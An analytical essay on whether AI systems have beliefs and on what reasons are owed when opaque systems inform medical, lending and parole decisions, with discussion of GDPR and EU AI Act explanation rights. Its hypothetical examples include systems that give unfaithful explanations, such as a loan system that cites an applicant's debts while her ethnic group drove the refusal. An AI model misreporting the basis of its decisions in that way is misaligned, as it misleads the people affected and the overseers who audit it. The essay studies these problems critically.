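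Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state must meet to count as belief-like. It should mostly track the truth, it should be consistent with the model's other such states, researchers should be able to read it in the same way across subjects, and the model should use it. If the assistant believed that the patient had an embolism, for example, the state behind its diagnosis should also affect which drugs it recommends. Existing methods haven't found states that clearly meet all four conditions. Probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements. That may be a failure of the probes, but it means that nobody can yet determine whether a model has beliefs by examining its internal states.

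The argument that a model has beliefs is therefore strongest where its behaviour is stable, as with simple sums. It is weaker for diagnoses, which changed in several models when the same clinical facts were presented in a different voice. A system might have something like beliefs about arithmetic but nothing as settled about a particular patient.

### What users can conclude if the system has no beliefs

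If the assistant has no beliefs, its diagnosis is neither justified nor unjustified as a state of the assistant, and the dispute between Leite and the causal theorists doesn't apply to it. Most conclusions about the doctor still hold, because people can learn from something that has no beliefs, as they learn the temperature from a thermometer.

If Hattangadi and Schoubye are right that the assistant's outputs are not literally true or false, some conclusions need rewording. The assistant's track record can't be the share of its outputs that are true, but it can be the share of cases in which a doctor who read the output in the usual way would have formed a true belief. If that share is 90%, she has the same reason for confidence as before. Hattangadi and Schoubye themselves think people gain knowledge from chatbots by treating the text as if a competent speaker had produced it. Similarly,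 a meaningless explanation can't be a false statement, but the doctor's belief that the readings produced the diagnosis is still false. If reruns show that the diagnosis is right in only 60% of such cases, her confidence should still fall to 60%.

A doctor can't treat the assistant's diagnosis as testimony, in which a speaker vouches for what she says. Hattangadi and Schoubye ask whether users who mistake outputs for assertions lose their justification when they learn of the mistake. As with a false explanation, that should depend on what they were relying on. A doctor who relied on the assistant's track record keeps her justification, but one who trusted the assistant only because she thought it sincerely stood behind its answer loses hers.

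Even if the assistant does have beliefs, Peters's argument gives the doctor a reason to be careful with its explanations. When a colleague says she relied on the oxygen level, the doctor can expect her to rely on it with the next patient, and can hold her to account if she doesn't. People may carry this expectation over to an AI system because its explanations sound like a colleague's. Peters suggests telling them that the system doesn't regulate itself to fit the reasons it gives, but recognises that this warning could also make people distrust answers that are usually right. A hospital could reduce that risk by giving doctors the assistant's success rate along with the warning.

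## When a person affected by a decision is owed reasons

The doctor mainly needs to know whether the assistant's answer is true. The person the answer is about may need more, especially if someone uses the answer to decide what happens to him.

*Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) discusses a system, loosely modelled on one from Stanford University, that estimates when a patient will die. If the system is very reliable, a doctor can justifiably believe its estimate, but that doesn't settle whether she should tell a patient who may not want to know. Explaining to him how the system works wouldn't settle it either.

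### From a prediction to a decision

Suppose a bank's system puts 1,000 loan applicants in a group with a 20% risk of not repaying, and 200 of them would in fact fail to repay. The prediction is accurate, but if the bank refuses them all, it turns away 800 people who would have repaid. When a doctor decides whether to treat a patient, the possible benefit and the possible harm both fall on that patient, but refusing a loan protects the bank by harming the applicant. The applicant can fairly ask why he should bear that harm, and the bank can't answer him by showing that its prediction was accurate.

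In *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, Smart, James and colleagues (2020) accept the reliabilist view that people can be justified in believing a reliable program without knowing how it works. But they argue that reliability can't supply the moral justification needed when courts use programs to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend, or lenders use them to judge who should get credit. The person affected must be able to contest the decision, for example by offering new information that could overturn it. Someone must also be accountable for the decision and able to show how it fits the moral limits of the setting. A program can be highly reliable and meet neither requirement. For example, a prisoner can't present extenuating circumstances to a program that only calculates a risk score. The score can be based on how often people in a large group are arrested again, but that doesn't explain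 why he in particular would be.

Their remedy is to surround the program with human procedures, which they call a moral "wrapper". Such procedures need not reveal how the program works. An official with the power to overturn the score could listen to the prisoner and take responsibility for the result.

Part of this argument is out of date. In 2020 nobody could change a risk model's output by reasoning with it, but a language model can read a prisoner's account of his circumstances and revise its answer. It might also give way to someone who had no good case but insisted, so a hearing before a model would need testing. A more lasting difficulty is that people need to know what to contest. If a prisoner's score is high because his record includes another man's conviction, and he doesn't know this, he might spend his whole appeal describing his new job and leave the error unchallenged.

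### Justifying a decision without explaining it

Babic and colleagues agree that decision-makers can owe people reasons, but deny that these must be the reasons that produced the decision. They say that someone who asks for an explanation expects a motivating reason, which the usual tools for explaining opaque systems can't provide.

One such tool, LIME, takes a single decision, such as a bank's refusal to lend to an applicant, Steve, and builds a simple model that gives the same result for him. The bank then reports that model's weights for income and debt as the explanation. A simple model built for another applicant, Stacey, would have different weights, because each simple model approximates the bank's system only for cases close to the one it was built for.

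Another tool, SHAP, divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory. Suppose Alice and Bob share a taxi that costs $20. If Alice books it, her ride costs $10 and adding Bob costs another $10. If Bob books it, his ride costs $15 and adding Alice costs $5. Each person's share is the average of what that person adds:

Alice: (10 + 5) / 2 = $7.50

Bob: (15 + 10) / 2 = $12.50

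SHAP assigns each input, such as income or debt, a share of the prediction. The shares add up to the prediction, but the system may not have reached it by adding anything like them.

Babic and colleagues argue that these tools don't produce good normative reasons either, because approximating a system's outputs does not show what is morally relevant.

They then separate trust from understanding. People have trusted paracetamol for decades, though nobody fully understands how it relieves pain, because they trust the trials and the institutions that assess drugs. Understanding isn't enough for trust either. If a simple formula for allocating donated organs weighed all the right factors but also lowered the chances of anyone who drives a red sports car, people who understood it would trust it less.

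On this view, decision-makers owe a morally acceptable case for how the system distributes benefits and harms. Babic and colleagues imagine a patient, Tom, whom an automated system has placed low in a queue for kidneys. To justify his place, someone would have to compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and the healthy years he would gain with those of other patients. Some limits, such as a ban on considering race, might also apply whatever the consequences. Suppose the queue puts 50 White patients in their fifties who are in poor health ahead of 50 Black patients in their twenties who are in good health, and Tom, who is Black, is 57th. Babic and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could justify this order, though they note that someone might try if a fair lottery had produced it.

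On one view, not every output of an AI system needs a justification. Nobody needs one for each trade that a financial algorithm makes, but a patient who is denied scarce treatment may have a right to one. Giving reasons exposes decision-makers to challenge and can also show respect for the person who loses out. On the same view, people can trust a system that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody can explain it.

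They are right that a faithful explanation wouldn't make Tom's place fair. But their claim that justification needs only normative reasons is harder to accept, because their own examples depend on facts about causes. People distrust the organ formula only because they can see the rule about sports cars. In an opaque system the same rule might go unnoticed, since most patients low in the queue would have some medical reason for being there. And no one can tell whether race affected the decision about Tom without evidence of what did affect it. In another of their examples, a hospital treats the sickest flu patients first, and Black patients are four times as likely as White patients to miss out. They say this disparity needn't undermine the policy if the White patients are sicker, but may well do so if the hospital is worse at recognising illness in Black patients.

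Their criticism of LIME and SHAP doesn't rule out establishing such facts. Both tools are meant to summarise how a system weighed all its inputs. Rerunning a case with one factor changed is a much smaller task, and it can still show that the factor mattered.

### Appeal courts and government agencies

Babic and colleagues support their view with an analogy from American law. An appeal judge usually accepts the facts as the trial judge found them and considers whether his written reasons are sound. She doesn't investigate what motivated him, even if she suspects that he favours the police because he used to be a prosecutor. Babic and colleagues allow an exception for evidence of a bribe. An appeal court can even uphold a correct judgment for a reason the trial judge never gave, which is much like justifying an AI system's decision after the fact.

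American courts treat government agencies differently, generally judging their decisions by the reasons they gave at the time. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had refused to let a company's managers benefit fully from shares they bought during its reorganisation, saying that principles from earlier court decisions required this. The Supreme Court disagreed and refused to uphold the order on other grounds the commission offered later. Congress had given the choice to the commission, so judges could not assume that it would have made the same choice for a different reason. The commission then reconsidered and reached the same result for new reasons, which the Court accepted in 1947.

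The Court applied the rule again in *DHS v. Regents* (2020). The Department of Homeland Security had ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had come to the United States as children. Nine months later, a new secretary defended the decision in a memorandum that gave further reasons. The Court largely set these aside, judged the decision by the original reasons and found them inadequate. It said the rule makes agencies more accountable and spares their challengers from having to answer reasons that keep changing.

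An automated loan refusal is more like an agency's decision than a trial judgment, although the rule in *Chenery* doesn't bind private banks. Banks have considerable discretion over whom to lend to, so a good reason for refusing an applicant doesn't show that the bank would have refused her for it. If the bank can choose its reasons later, an applicant who proves that it recorded her debts wrongly may then be told that the real problem is her new job. Holding the bank to the reasons it first gave would prevent this.

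But the agency rule doesn't ensure that those reasons are true. It holds agencies to the reasons they gave, and courts seldom check whether those were the real ones. In a rare exception in 2019, the Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because it seemed contrived. When software makes the decision, the fact that a reason was given at the time is even weaker evidence that it is true. Peters argues that a manager who has to state her reasons may start to decide by them, but a program can give a false explanation as it refuses a loan.

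### A good reason and a forbidden cause

Suppose a bank's policy allows it to refuse anyone whose debt payments take more than 40% of their income, though it often lends to such people anyway. Amina's payments take 45%. The bank's system refuses her and cites her debts. The figure is correct and is a good reason to refuse her. But when an auditor reruns her application with only her ethnic group changed, the system approves it.

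The bank has wronged Amina, even though it could have refused her fairly. It lends to other people with the same debts, and it would have lent to her if she had belonged to another group.

Nobody could discover this by judging the explanation as an argument. Suppose 200 applicants have debts like Amina's, 100 from her group and 100 from another. The system approves 20 from her group and 60 from the other. Each of the 80 refusals in her group has the same good reason behind it. The gap in approval rates is suspicious, but it could have an innocent cause, such as a difference in savings. So the auditor reruns the 80 refused applications with only the group changed, and the system approves 40 of them. This is strong evidence that ethnic group made the difference in about half the refusals. (The auditor should also rerun them unchanged, in case the system sometimes reverses its decisions at random.)

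Such a test can miss a forbidden factor. If the system infers ethnic group from names or postcodes, changing only the recorded group will have no effect. The auditor could change the postcode too, but postcodes may also reflect things a lender can properly consider, such as local house prices. And if Amina's debts and her ethnic group were each enough for a refusal, the bank would still refuse her if only one of them were changed. People may disagree about whether the bank wrongs someone it would have refused anyway, but it has at least used a factor it had no right to use.

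Babic and colleagues could accept all this. They allow a justification to cover the process as well as the outcome, and they say that a misleading story makes a worse justification. But then justifying a decision requires some evidence about what caused it, though not a full explanation. The bank doesn't need to show everything that led to the refusal if it can show that the applicant's ethnic group didn't contribute to it.

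### What European law requires

European Union law gives people a right to some of this evidence. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer, known in the case as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet later told her that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and sent her a score that showed very good credit standing. A court in Vienna saw clear signs that this information was false.

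The Vienna court referred questions about the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), that court interpreted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It held that a person significantly affected by a decision based solely on automated processing can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be clear and short enough for her to understand which of her data the system used, so that she can contest the decision. A complex formula or a detailed list of every step does not meet this requirement. For a credit profile, it may be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result.

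An unfaithful explanation would therefore fail. The Court considered nearly the same situation and said that if the profile behind the refusal differed from the result Dun & Bradstreet gave CK, the firm has to explain how it reached the actual profile. An incomplete explanation can pass if it leaves out only technical detail. But suppose a bank truthfully told Amina that she would have got the loan with lower debts, and didn't mention that the system had also used her ethnic group. She still wouldn't know which of her data the system had used, so this explanation should fail too.

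Amina might have no way to tell that it had failed. The Vienna court's expert thought CK should also receive a list of scores that the firm had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year, so that she could check what the firm told her. The Court of Justice did not require this. If a firm objects that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The authority or court could detect a false explanation even when the applicant couldn't.

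Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to an explanation from organisations that base decisions on certain high-risk AI systems. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The system need not have decided alone, so the article can apply where a bank employee made the final choice. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation, notes. A diagnostic assistant sold as a medical device would generally fall under a different list of high-risk systems, which Article 86 doesn't cover.

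Article 86 has no phrase like "actually applied", so it is less clear that an unfaithful explanation would breach it. A bank that misdescribed the system's role would plainly breach it. But suppose the bank correctly told Amina that an employee had relied on the system's score, then repeated the system's own false account of that score. If the account is one of the main elements of the decision, it is hard to see how a false one could be meaningful. The bank might answer that the main elements are only the grounds on which its employee acted. An incomplete explanation would be more likely to comply, since the article requires only the main elements.

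Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026 under the EU AI Act's original timetable. An amendment published in July 2026 kept that as the Act's general starting date but postponed most of the rules on high-risk systems, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For systems such as credit scoring, the rules in Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a later chapter, so its date appears to be unchanged. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, and a bank could argue that Article 86 does not cover any system until they take effect. For now, an applicant refused automatically by a system has a more secure claim under the GDPR.

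### Reasons that scientists owe one another

Scientists owe reasons to colleagues who will build on their results. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists who rely on opaque AI systems may be unable to provide them.

Koskinen starts from the common view that modern science depends on trust, since no member of a large research team can check everything the others do. Trust is more than reliance because it can be betrayed, and only someone who can take responsibility can betray it. A scientist who uses an instrument she doesn't understand trusts the people who designed it and do understand it. Koskinen argues that there are no such people for an opaque AI system. For example, researchers designed a small, colourful printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, but it isn't entirely clear why it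 works. Koskinen thinks computational reliabilism doesn't solve this problem, because it gives scientists grounds for relying on a system without giving them anyone to trust.

Human minds are opaque too, but Koskinen replies that scientists must justify their claims with public reasons that others can examine, not with what happens in their heads. Those reasons needn't resemble the thinking that led to the claim. A claim from an opaque AI system may have no such independent reason to support it, only a rough account of what the system did. Koskinen exempts cases like Duede's, in which AI suggests an idea and scientists justify it separately.

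Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, answers that people can take responsibility for things they don't fully understand. Parents are commonly liable for damage done by a three-year-old, even though they may not know why the child did it. Developers can take responsibility for an AI system by designing, monitoring and controlling it so that it is reliable and follows accepted procedures. If responsibility required full understanding, companies could escape it by pointing out that their systems are opaque. Peters adds that the reasons scientists give publicly may themselves be rationalisations, which colleagues accept if they are plausible and fit the data.

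Koskinen responded that scientists can publish everything others need to evaluate a conclusion, whereas an after-the-fact analysis of an AI system doesn't let anyone check whether the system's classifications were acceptable. In *Living with Uncertainty* (2024), Peters imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a scan and supports the diagnosis by pointing to plaques in the brain, describing her training and citing her record of accuracy. Peters thinks explanation tools can provide similar support for an AI system by highlighting the features it used and reporting its training and accuracy. Developers can test whether those features mattered by masking or altering them, and can check whether race or gender had an undue influence.

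Pointing to plaques differs from highlighting part of a scan, however, because colleagues can look at the plaques themselves and know from other research that plaques are a sign of the disease. A tool that highlights part of a scan shows only what influenced the system, which might be a mark left by the scanner. The highlighted area becomes a reason for the diagnosis only if someone can independently connect it with the disease. Oh and Jin similarly argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that a reliable model and a faithful explanation don't together justify a claim about how the phenomenon is structured. The model and explanation can support hypotheses, but only with outside evidence.

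Koskinen's position also needs a qualification, because a published test of a system is itself a public reason. Suppose an AI system sorts a million galaxies by shape, and astronomers check a random 1,000 and find 20 mistakes. They can publish the check, and anyone can repeat it. The check justifies the claim that roughly 2% of the labels are wrong, even though nobody can give a separate reason for each label. That would be enough for many studies of galaxies. But Amina wants to know why the bank refused her, and learning that its system makes mistakes in 2% of cases wouldn't tell her.
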